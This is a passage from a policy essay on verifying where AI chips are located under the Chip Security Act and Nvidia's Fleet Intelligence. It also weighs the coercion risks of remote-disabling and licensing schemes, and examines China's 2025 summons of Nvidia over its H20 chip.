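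Supporters argue that the bill needs no invasive data. CAIS Action Fund emphasises that companies, rather than the government, would prove that their chips are in authorised places. The Washington Examiner article adds that the bill requires companies only to detect and report possible diversions, without handing over proprietary information or customer data. That is a fair description of what pings require, but the optional record would go further by listing users as well as places. Rehman wants Commerce to be required to keep that record.

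### How Fleet Intelligence became a requirement

Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps data-centre operators monitor their graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. Nvidia published the program's source code and stressed that the program could not disable chips or change how they work. At the time, Jacobs described the tool as voluntary in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, and thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

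In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence tool if they wanted to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so companies that refused would miss out on that access. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. It said the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

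The aim is now export enforcement. When the Commerce Department audits a company, the software would show which chips the company has and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery. It has not said what happens to a company that fails a check, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nor has it said when the requirement starts or exactly how the location check will work in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

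Location is only part of what the software collects. According to Jacobs, it also records:

- how busy each GPU is and how much of its memory bandwidth it uses;
- how well the links between machines perform;
- power use, including short spikes, and signs of overheating;
- the software, drivers and settings on each server.

The software works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. TecnoAndroid reports that on Blackwell and Vera Rubin it can also use attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

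### Does this count as repurposing?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an example of repurposing, which means using a mechanism built for one aim for another. Nvidia presented it as a tool for running data centres, and less than a year later made it compulsory for some customers as a tool for catching smugglers. The case is fairly mild because observers could see the export use coming. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the launch that the software could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

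Location checks on exported chips are weak evidence for the fear that governments would misuse tools built to check an AI agreement. Nobody built Fleet Intelligence or the Chip Security Act's mechanisms to check one. Export enforcement came first, and some researchers now hope to use its tools for an agreement later. Even if researchers stopped all work on treaty verification, Washington would probably still track exported chips, so less of the harm from that tracking can fairly be blamed on building verification tools early.

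The case does show how quickly a voluntary tool can become compulsory. Nvidia imposed its requirement without a new law, using its control over scarce chips and acting under pressure from Congress. That pressure had grown in November after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules. A private company that controlled a treaty tool could change its purpose in the same way, without giving its designers or the countries that had accepted it any say.

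Stricter controls than location checks are already under discussion. Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, will propose a law next year requiring advanced chips to check a licence before connecting. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of pings, suggests that regulators might one day use on-chip mechanisms to lock or slow down chips in restricted places.

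### What could the data reveal?

A bare yes/no check raises little surveillance concern because it would show only that a particular chip was switched on and probably outside China. Even an estimate accurate to 60 miles would not be precise enough to identify a building. A complete set of such estimates would be more sensitive, because it would show Washington roughly how much American-made computing power each country had and whether the amount was growing. The governments of Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might reasonably regard that as intelligence about their economies.

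Someone with Fleet Intelligence's other data, on chip activity, power and network traffic, could probably tell when a company had started a large training run and estimate its size. They wouldn't need to see the model or its training data. Training keeps chips and the links between them busy for weeks, while the load on chips that serve customers rises and falls with demand. Daley's worry about software that could reveal a laboratory's schedule applies here too.

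It is unclear how much of this data Nvidia sees. It goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see if its chips turn up in forbidden regions. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Accounts of the November requirement mention only the identity and location of chips, so auditors might never see the rest. Nobody has shown that Nvidia or the US government uses the activity data to spy on customers.

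But a foreign company can't check that it never will. An American company, bound by American law, would hold its data, and the requirement applies only outside the United States. Chinese officials had already raised location tracking when they questioned Nvidia about its H20 chips in 2025, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

Nvidia could address much of the surveillance concern by collecting less data. An export audit needs each chip's identity and location, and perhaps proof that nobody has tampered with the chip, but not records of how busy it was. Nvidia could let neoclouds meet the requirement with a program that sends only the location information. This would cost Nvidia little, though it may have commercial reasons to want the full version in wide use.

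### Tracking instead of bans?

Supporters hope location checks will let the United States sell more chips. A government that can't tell where chips end up may refuse sales to whole countries, but tracking would let it approve honest buyers in places where smugglers also operate. The original bill describes this hope and would have required Commerce to report for several years on whether it could relax export rules for chips with approved mechanisms.

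New export rules show why the idea appeals to sellers. In November, Commerce began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region". His customers had already passed background checks and now faced another layer of compliance. He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval.

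So far, though, Washington has added tracking to its restrictions without relaxing them. The new licence rules and Nvidia's tracking requirement arrived in the same month. The defence package that includes the Chip Security Act would also block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. The Congressional Budget Office expects Commerce to refuse more licences under the Act. Its estimate is about the federal budget and doesn't predict how export policy might change once the system worked, so more exports could still follow. But the original bill asked Commerce only for recommendations, which a future administration could ignore.

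The chip industry's main objection has been that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately been confident they could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Infobae's report on the interview adds that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found pings to be the cheapest available option.

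Nvidia's decision to impose its own tracking requirement weakens the objection that location checks aren't feasible, at least for large data centres with internet connections. The method may still not work for some covered chips, such as those in small companies, universities and offline sites, where the bill's alternative of audits would matter most.

Costs are harder to judge. The budget office expects private companies to spend less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. But its estimate covers only a duty to supply information on request. It leaves out what chipmakers and exporters would spend on the tracking itself, because the law doesn't count conditions on export licences as mandates.

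Nvidia also objects on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A ping check adds little for hackers to attack, because it mostly reuses a signing function that the chips already have. A monitoring program on every server adds more, and a central store of data about much of the world's AI hardware would be an obvious target for spies. The original bill required Commerce to study whether further mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities. The security objection is a better argument against collecting detailed data than against location checks in general.

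Finally, opponents doubt that smuggling is large enough to justify location checks. Nvidia says the authorities and the press have found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the capacity China already has. The evidence is mixed. C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, a tiny amount beside Nvidia's sales. It also linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, though these don't prove smuggling. According to Tom's Hardware, US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached China through intermediaries. A working location system would help show how much smuggling there is, which gives both sides a reason to want one.

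### What would an AI agreement gain?

Avellar argues that export enforcement could serve as a trial for tools that a later agreement would need, and would be useful in the meantime. Rehman makes a similar case for the record of chip locations, which could help to verify a treaty. They are right that practice would help, because engineers would learn how often chips in permitted locations fail to respond, how many servers a region needs and how smugglers try to cheat.

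The Chip Security Act applies to chips under US export controls that go abroad. It would not cover chips inside the United States or chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, which are the chips an agreement between Washington and Beijing would mostly concern. The Act's location records would help mainly with third countries, where either side might hide a training run, and even there they could not show who was renting the chips.

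The record would also have to be nearly complete to support a cap on training. Suppose, for illustration, that a chipmaker has sold a million chips abroad and 98% of them respond to pings. If each of the missing 20,000 could perform 10^15 operations a second, together they could do about 5 × 10^25 operations in a 30-day month, five times a cap of 10^25. To bring the missing capacity below the cap, verifiers would have to account for all but about 3,900 chips, or 99.6%. Some chips will always be broken, in storage or offline for legitimate reasons, so inspectors would still have to look for many of the missing ones.

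Smugglers are also easier opponents than states. If pings caught most smugglers over several years, that would show the system worked against people with limited money and skill. A government that wanted to break an AI treaty could afford laboratories to extract keys and could order its data centres to cooperate.

China would have the opposite problem in checking American chips. It could avoid relying on American measurements by timing the replies from its own servers, but it would have to trust that Nvidia had given each key to only one chip. If Washington ordered Nvidia to put copies of some keys into decoy machines, the decoys could answer from declared sites while the real chips ran somewhere else. The two sides would need some way to oversee how manufacturers create and install keys, and the export system doesn't require one.

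Treaty verifiers would learn more from Fleet Intelligence's detailed data than from location. Records of activity and network traffic could help them judge whether a cluster was training a model or only running finished ones, which matters for two of the rules that states might agree on. But these records would also reveal the most about a company's work. China would be unlikely to let its data centres send them through an American company's cloud, and the United States would surely refuse to send its own through a Chinese company's.

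## Could remote disabling be used to coerce other states?

A location check can show that a chip has probably gone to the wrong country, but the chip will keep working there. Some proposals would let someone disable it remotely. That would hurt a smuggler or a treaty-breaker far more than a report to a regulator would, but it would work just as well against a buyer who had broken no rule. Before an agreement, a government with this power would face only the limits it set for itself.

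### Why some proposals join detection to punishment

In arms control, inspectors usually report what they find and governments decide how to respond. The Chip Security Act follows the same pattern. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes would require companies to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. A June amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), weakened this to a rule that "may include" such a duty. Neither passage provides for disabling the chip.

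In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe flexHEG, a device that sits in a sealed case with the AI chip. Enforcement is optional in their design, but they explain why a designer might want it. They argue that threats of punishment fail against terrorists who don't care about being punished and against states strong enough to resist. A chip that stops by itself doesn't depend on such threats.

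A lock could also act faster than sanctions, since a forbidden training run might finish before governments had agreed on them. It would work even on smuggled chips, where there may be nobody to sanction because nobody knows who has them.

An automatic lock leaves no room for human judgement. An official who hears that a chip has failed a check can ask whether its connection is bad before doing anything, but the lock disables the chip immediately. If 1% of compliant chips failed a check by accident, a company with 10,000 of them would lose the use of 100 until someone corrected the mistake.

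### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing makes stopping the default. A chip needs regular permission to keep working:

1. **Identity.** The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key. It also stores the licence issuer's public key in the chip, so that the chip can recognise a genuine licence.
2. **Signed licence.** The issuer signs a short file that names the chip and sets a limit.
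3. **Limit.** The licence lasts for a fixed time, such as 90 days, or for a fixed number of operations. The chip needs a clock or counter that its owner can't reset, because otherwise one licence would last for ever.
4. **Renewal.** Before the limit, the owner asks for a new licence. The issuer may first want evidence, such as proof of the chip's location.
5. **Refusal.** The issuer sends nothing. The old licence runs out, and the chip stops or slows down.

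The scheme is "offline" because the chip never has to connect to the internet. A technician could carry the new licence into the data centre on a memory stick. This makes the scheme harder to escape than a remote shutdown command, because an owner could block the command by unplugging the network, but the licence would still run out.

A compulsory update can also be used to disable a chip remotely. In the flexHEG design, the chip could require new firmware (its built-in control software) about every three months and stop working without it. Petrie and colleagues want this so that every device gets security fixes and new rules. But whoever approves the updates could also withhold them, and the chip would then stop within about three months. The owner of an ordinary chip can usually ignore an update and keep using the chip.

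### What a refusal would do

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips on 90-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly. If the issuer stops renewing the licences, about 111 chips stop working each day, so half have stopped after 45 days and all have stopped after 90. Over those 90 days, the company gets half of its normal computing.

The table compares this with a shorter licence and with an ordinary export ban, which only stops the company from replacing old chips. It assumes that chips last five years and that their ages are also spread evenly.

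| Days after the decision | Working chips, 90-day licences | Working chips, 30-day licences | Working chips, export ban only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 9,222 | 7,667 | 9,962 |
| 30 | 6,667 | 0 | 9,836 |
| 45 | 5,000 | 0 | 9,753 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 9,507 |

Refusing to renew 90-day licences threatens the computing a country already has, while an export ban mostly threatens its future computing. The ban removes five or six chips a day, so refusing to renew the licences works about 20 times as fast.

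How urgent the threat would be depends on how the licences work. If owners could renew whenever they liked, a company worried about refusal would renew every chip every day. A refusal would then have no effect for almost 90 days, leaving about three months for talks before the whole fleet stopped. If the licence counted operations instead of days, the owner could make it last longer by using the chips less. The issuer could also shorten the licences when relations got worse. Petrie and colleagues want the update interval to be adjustable to suit the situation, but this would also let whoever controls it make a threat more urgent.

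### The coercion argument

Whoever holds the signing key can threaten the buyer at any time, including over issues unrelated to AI. A government could hint that renewals might slow down unless the buyer changed its tariffs, closed a port to another country's navy or voted a certain way at the United Nations. It could also delay renewals without openly refusing them and blame paperwork.

Remote disabling is also easy to use on a small scale. An issuer could let 5% of the licences lapse, wait for a response, and restore them the next day. Bombing a data centre or banning a whole company is much harder to undo. Threats that are easy to carry out and reverse are usually more credible.

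Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that supporters of tracking and remote disabling overlook that the two together would be "an enormous transfer of power to one actor", the United States. For most buyers, these mechanisms would mean that the US government could disable equipment they had paid for, though much of the discussion treats them as a way of keeping chips from dangerous people.

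An agreement would not remove a government's power to disable other countries' chips, but it could limit it. The text could define a breach, name a body to judge it and allow the other side to respond if someone misused the mechanism. A state that disabled chips over a trade dispute would then be violating the agreement. Before an agreement, none of these limits exist, and the seller's government can change its own laws. Having the power could also make an agreement less likely, because a government that can already disable other countries' chips has less reason to share control of the mechanism.

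If Washington disabled another country's chips even once, every other customer would see that it might be next, and some would buy Chinese chips instead. That risk limits the threat, but the chipmaker would bear most of the loss, while the government would get the diplomatic benefit. Even a chipmaker that wanted to protect its customers might have to obey an order to disable their chips.

China would also be less exposed than many American allies. Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it had a licence to ship there, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Even so, buyers there paid Nvidia $2.4 billion for weaker chips between August and October. A lock built into new American chips would not affect China's own Huawei chips and might not affect older Nvidia chips. Malaysia,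 the Gulf states and much of Europe would be far easier to pressure.

This weakens the case for building such locks before a deal between Washington and Beijing. The locks would give the United States the least control over China, whose compliance it most wants to secure, and the most control over countries that probably wouldn't be the main parties to the deal.

### A stolen key

An attacker who stole the key for a shutdown command could stop every chip that obeyed it, whatever the key's original owner intended. Under a licensing scheme, a thief with the licence key could issue valid licences, which would let smuggled chips run but would not stop anyone's chips. To stop chips, an attacker would have to steal the key that signs firmware and get new firmware installed, or knock out the licensing service. In the example above, a ten-day outage would stop about 1,100 chips, even though nobody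 had decided to punish their owner.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a related objection to the bill, that the further mechanisms the government would study could include a kill switch. The clause on kill switches in a later text reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Long licences, spare issuing sites and a grace period after a licence expires would make an outage less damaging. Each also gives a cheat more time, so a designer can't fully protect honest owners without weakening enforcement.

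### Who wants chips that can stop

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compare AI chips to weapons of mass destruction. To keep the chips from rogue actors, they suggest that a chip could use pings to check its location and "automatically deactivate or limit its functionality" if it had moved to an unauthorised area. According to Kellerman, they also discuss tamper-proof seals and chips that work only with other approved chips.

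Under this scheme, a chip would disable itself based on its location, without anyone sending a command. But somebody has to decide which areas are authorised. If that person could change the list after the sale, they could disable every chip in a country by removing it from the list. A list fixed at the factory would be safer for buyers, but nobody could update it if an honest owner wanted to move its chips to a new area.

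The same paper is best known for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that states would deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A government that took this threat seriously could reasonably see a foreign-controlled mechanism for disabling its chips as sabotage prepared in advance.

The flexHEG reports offer a wider set of options:

- A chip could stop if it can't prove that it is near a trusted location.
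- It could need a valid licence only for certain work, such as training above a set amount of computation.
- It could require the approval of several states before a large new training run.
- It could block especially risky kinds of training without anyone's decision.
- If someone opened the case, it could destroy itself by blowing tiny fuses.

Some of these would be much less useful for coercion. If chips needed a licence only for very large training runs, a hostile issuer could delay a country's most ambitious AI projects but not switch off its hospitals' software. Petrie and colleagues also want the tamper response to be separate from the rest of the mechanism, with no way to trigger it remotely. They leave open who sets the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states, and whether the design could be used for coercion depends on who has that authority.

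### Nvidia's refusal

In August 2025, days after Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about its H20 chips, the company published a statement called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." In it, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that any built-in control would give hackers a single point to attack. His main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that let the government obtain the keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber also rejected comparisons with phones that can be erased remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

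Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to take this view. Foreign customers would probably pay less for a chip that Washington could stop, and some wouldn't buy it at all. The company also fights hard against rules it dislikes. According to Eastland, Senator Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million opposing an earlier bill that would have given American buyers first claim on its AI chips.

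Nvidia's public statements may also be incomplete. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Representative Foster's account that the company was privately confident about tracking chips, but this doesn't show that Nvidia can disable them.

Reber's security argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives. It works best against secret controls and against a single key that can disable every chip. It is weaker against an open design that buyers can inspect and that requires a licence only for very large training runs. It also leaves open what a government should do about a large cluster of smuggled chips.

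### Cases of goods disabled after sale

In the best-known example, Russian troops in 2022 took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and sent some of it to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. A Ukrainian businessman told CNN that the thieves couldn't start the machines because somebody had locked them remotely. They were apparently looking for people who could get around the lock, and he thought they could at least sell the machines for parts.

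This shows that a supplier can disable expensive goods remotely, even in a war zone. But the dealer had not sold these machines and they were clearly stolen, so disabling them protected property rather than putting pressure on a customer. The case applies well to smuggled chips. It is weaker evidence about a government that bought its chips legally, although the same lock would probably work against a paying customer.

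A dispute over Polish trains is closer to the hidden switch that buyers might fear. In December 2023, security researchers from the group Dragon Sector said they had found code in trains made by Newag that stopped the trains from running after they had spent time at competitors' workshops. An independent workshop had hired the group because trains it had repaired wouldn't start. Newag denied responsibility for the code and sued. If the researchers are right, Newag put a location-based lock in its trains without telling the buyers, and experts found it only after trains had stopped working. A lock in an AI chip could be harder to find, since the buyer would have to examine both the firmware and billions of transistors.

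The F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, shows that a seller may not need an off switch to coerce a buyer. Kellerman rejects the rumour that the jet has one, but quotes a Wired piece by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how it depends on the United States. It needs constant maintenance, software updates and American intelligence data, all of which Washington could cut off. AI chips also depend on their maker for software updates, but would usually keep working for years without them. A lock on chips would therefore add more to Washington's power over buyers than a lock on jets would.

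No government in these cases disabled another country's purchases to force it to do something. The coercion argument rests on what a government could do and might want to do. It has little precedent, though partly because few goods have had such locks.

### Has a chipmaker ever done it?

No chipmaker appears to have acknowledged disabling deployed AI chips over an export violation. Sharma (2026) warns about the danger in a newspaper column, *'Kill switch'*, but knows of no widely documented case involving Nvidia, AMD or Intel. He also points out that a chip's monitoring functions can't shut it down on their own. Firmware has to act on the readings, as it does when a chip overheats, and someone would have to deliberately add a rule about exports.

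Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, is consistent with this. Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he did not think Megaspeed had diverted them.

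His evidence also suggests that disabling would be difficult to target. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines then pass to data centres and cloud companies, and he said that it can see very little of what happens after the first sale. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed because it was not allowed to open certain boxes at one site. A company that could stop its chips remotely would presumably have come under heavy pressure to do so, but accounts of the hearing mention only stopping sales.

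The lack of known cases doesn't prove that no company has disabled chips remotely. Sharma notes that manufacturers disclose little about such functions, and a company that had disabled chips might not admit it. He also expects that the next chips could have a switch without their buyers knowing, but offers no evidence. Foster's planned bill on licence checks is a more concrete sign that the practice could begin.

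### Would joint keys remove the threat?

Designers can split a signing key between two states so that neither can sign alone. But whether this protects a buyer depends on what the chip does when the states disagree.

| Rule for renewing a licence | Who can stop a chip | Does it work against a state that breaks the rules? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both states must sign | Either state alone | Yes |
| One state's signature is enough | Only both together | No, because it can renew its own licences |
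| Two of three must sign: the two states and a neutral body | Any two together | Yes, if the neutral body agrees |

If a chip needs signatures from both states to keep running, either state can threaten its owner. If one signature is enough, that threat disappears, but the scheme can no longer punish either state, because each can sign for its own chips. It could still work against smugglers. In principle, a neutral third party would solve both problems. But Petrie and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust with that authority, which is partly why they proposed flexHEG.

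Each version requires the two sides to cooperate before the chips leave the factory. If Washington made the key alone and gave Beijing a share, Beijing couldn't know whether Washington had kept a copy. The two governments would have to create the key together, and Beijing would have to check that the chips accept no other key.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say such checks would involve placing representatives of each main bloc inside the factories and testing perhaps one device in 1,000 in detail. If p is the share tested and n the number of faulty devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 faulty devices, that is only about 63%, so they would add several other layers of checks.

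Another proposal is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs don't match. This would make it much harder for either bloc to fake a result. But either bloc could presumably stop the device by making its own processor give wrong answers.

If both sides installed remote disabling mechanisms, each could disable the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie think each bloc could build the sealed case that protects the other's chips. They reject this approach for the processor that enforces the rules, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

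Giving both countries equal power over each other's chips would also require the United States to let China disable chips in American data centres, and China to accept an American lock in Huawei's chips. Locks on exports would work in only one direction, because Washington can put a lock in the chips it exports but China sells few AI chips to American data centres. Neither government can force the other to accept such an arrangement. Even if both agreed, each could still threaten to disable the other's chips, with retaliation as the only restraint, and the side that relied less on AI would have more leverage.

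Without a full treaty on AI, the two sides could first agree to design a joint key system and test it in a laboratory, as Russian and American engineers did with their plutonium instruments. Even that would take a small agreement, which either government could refuse.

Other countries would have even less protection. Malaysia makes no leading AI chips, so it couldn't threaten to disable another country's. Aarne and Petrie think a country outside both blocs could trust a two-processor design as long as the blocs didn't collude. That would protect Malaysia against false results, but it would still have to stay on good terms with both blocs if either could lock the device.

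## Has early building made rivals and buyers more distrustful?

A mechanism can damage trust before anyone misuses it, and perhaps before anyone builds it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking exported chips but did not identify a hidden switch in the H20. Critics of early building can fairly cite this case, but Beijing also had reasons unrelated to tracking for discouraging the H20.

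### From tracking bills to the summons

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023, after the US tightened its export controls. The chip is poorly suited to training large models but good at running finished ones, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World (2025).

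The next month, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) also mentions a tracking proposal that Representative Bill Foster made in May.

In mid-July, Nvidia said the Trump administration had promised to grant H20 licences after all. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control devices remotely, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. Days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries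 of concern".

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates its notice, which gave these reasons:

- Serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. The CAC did not say what they were.
- American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.
- American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

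The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. It cited no test, incident or specific flaw. Even Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) referred only to "alleged" security risks, although the CAC had presented them as fact. Geopolitechs points out that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

The CAC was right about the lawmakers and partly right about the experts. Researchers had argued that recent Nvidia chips could support location checks with little new work. But nobody has shown publicly that Nvidia could shut down an H20 remotely, and the company denied that it could.

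The H20 case suggests that the earlier worked example was too optimistic in assuming that laboratory research provokes no distrust. To persuade Congress, supporters of tracking had to argue that the technology was nearly ready, which gave a Chinese regulator something to cite before Congress had passed anything. But those proposals concerned export enforcement, and research on checks that both sides would accept might be received differently.

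### What happened to demand

The day after Nvidia's denial, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on the company to prove that its chips were safe (Jiang, 2025, *'How can we trust you?'*). This is hard to prove because no practical inspection could rule out every hidden function.

Ten days after the summons, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and told consumers they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had also been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Tencent announced that it had enough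 chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Just before the summons, Reuters reported that strong Chinese demand had led Nvidia to order 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, according to DW. After Trump agreed to allow sales of the faster H200, Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). None of those chips had arrived by late May 2026.

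The first H200s were delivered in August to ByteDance and to Tencent, which a year earlier had no need of H20s. China allowed the chips in case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

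Prices also suggest that buyers still wanted the chips. Sen notes in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that a server with eight H200s reportedly cost about $900,000 in China by late October, roughly triple the price a year earlier. The import limits probably pushed prices up, so this doesn't show that demand had tripled. But buyers who feared remote shutdown would be unlikely to pay so much.

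Parts of China's defence sector wanted Nvidia chips too. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won contracts with military-linked institutions since 2022, though not every contract involved Nvidia products. *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron) reports that Bloomberg found at least seven universities with defence ties seeking access to H200 chips.

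This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the orders were for a single server, which a laboratory can keep off the internet, and many came before the summons. A researcher who needs a chip may also care less about backdoors than a security official does. Still, the distrust seems to have come mainly from the Chinese state, and companies bought what the state allowed.

### Why else might Beijing have objected?

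Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips long before any American lawmaker proposed tracking. In 2024 its planning agency introduced energy efficiency rules that technically barred the H20. Rhodium Group noted these rules shortly before the summons and listed the CAC's cybersecurity powers among the tools Beijing could use to steer buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

The CAC had used those powers before. In March 2023 it opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and in May it ruled that Micron had failed. Some operators of important infrastructure had to remove Micron's products. This was two years before the tracking bills, so Beijing did not need them to restrict an American chip on security grounds.

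American licence conditions are another possible cause. Under US rules from January 2026, H200s bound for China must first pass through the United States, where a third party tests them. The rules also cap sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, and the chips face a 25% tariff on entering the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Fudan writers say the transit and testing raised Chinese fears of tampering or backdoors. These rules came after the H20 summons, so they can't explain it, but they may help explain the slow arrival of the H200.

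The US government wanted to test the chips' performance and security, but the tests also required Chinese property to spend time in American hands. Treaty designers would face the same suspicion with any scheme that sent one side's chips to the other for inspection.

Finally, Beijing may have wanted leverage in its trade talks with Washington, which were under way at the time of the summons. A Taipei Times (2025) opinion article argued that China was stirring up security fears to give Huawei time to catch up and to keep pressure on Washington in the talks. American officials had begun to describe the earlier H20 ban as a bargaining chip, so Chinese officials had reason to treat the H20 the same way.

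| Explanation | What supports it | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of tracking or shutdown | The CAC's stated reasons; stricter guidance for government users | No published technical finding; some H200 imports went ahead as the Chip Security Act advanced |
| Support for Chinese chips | The 2024 energy rules; Micron; the 2026 import limits | The guidance focused on government users, although private companies buy most of the chips |
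| American licence conditions | Fudan's account of fears about testing | The H200 conditions came after the summons |
| Bargaining | The timing during trade talks | The limits lasted well beyond those talks |

These explanations can all be partly true. A government that already wants to replace American chips will find a security warning convenient and may also believe it.

The summons alone is weak evidence of which motive mattered most, because the reason given for it fits both. For illustration, suppose we start by treating real fear and industrial policy as equally likely. If a frightened government would summon Nvidia 80% of the time and a protectionist one 50% of the time, the summons raises the probability of real fear from 50% to about 62%. Now suppose that a frightened government would have published a technical finding within a year or so 40% of the time, and a protectionist one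 only 5%. The lack of a finding brings the probability back to about 50%. The real numbers are unknown, and a frightened government might keep its findings secret.

Better evidence would come from cases where the two motives predict different things:

- **The same rule with and without tracking.** If Beijing fears tracking, it should treat an American chip that can't report its location more leniently. If it wants to protect Huawei, it should be strictest with whichever chips compete with Huawei's, whether or not they can report anything.
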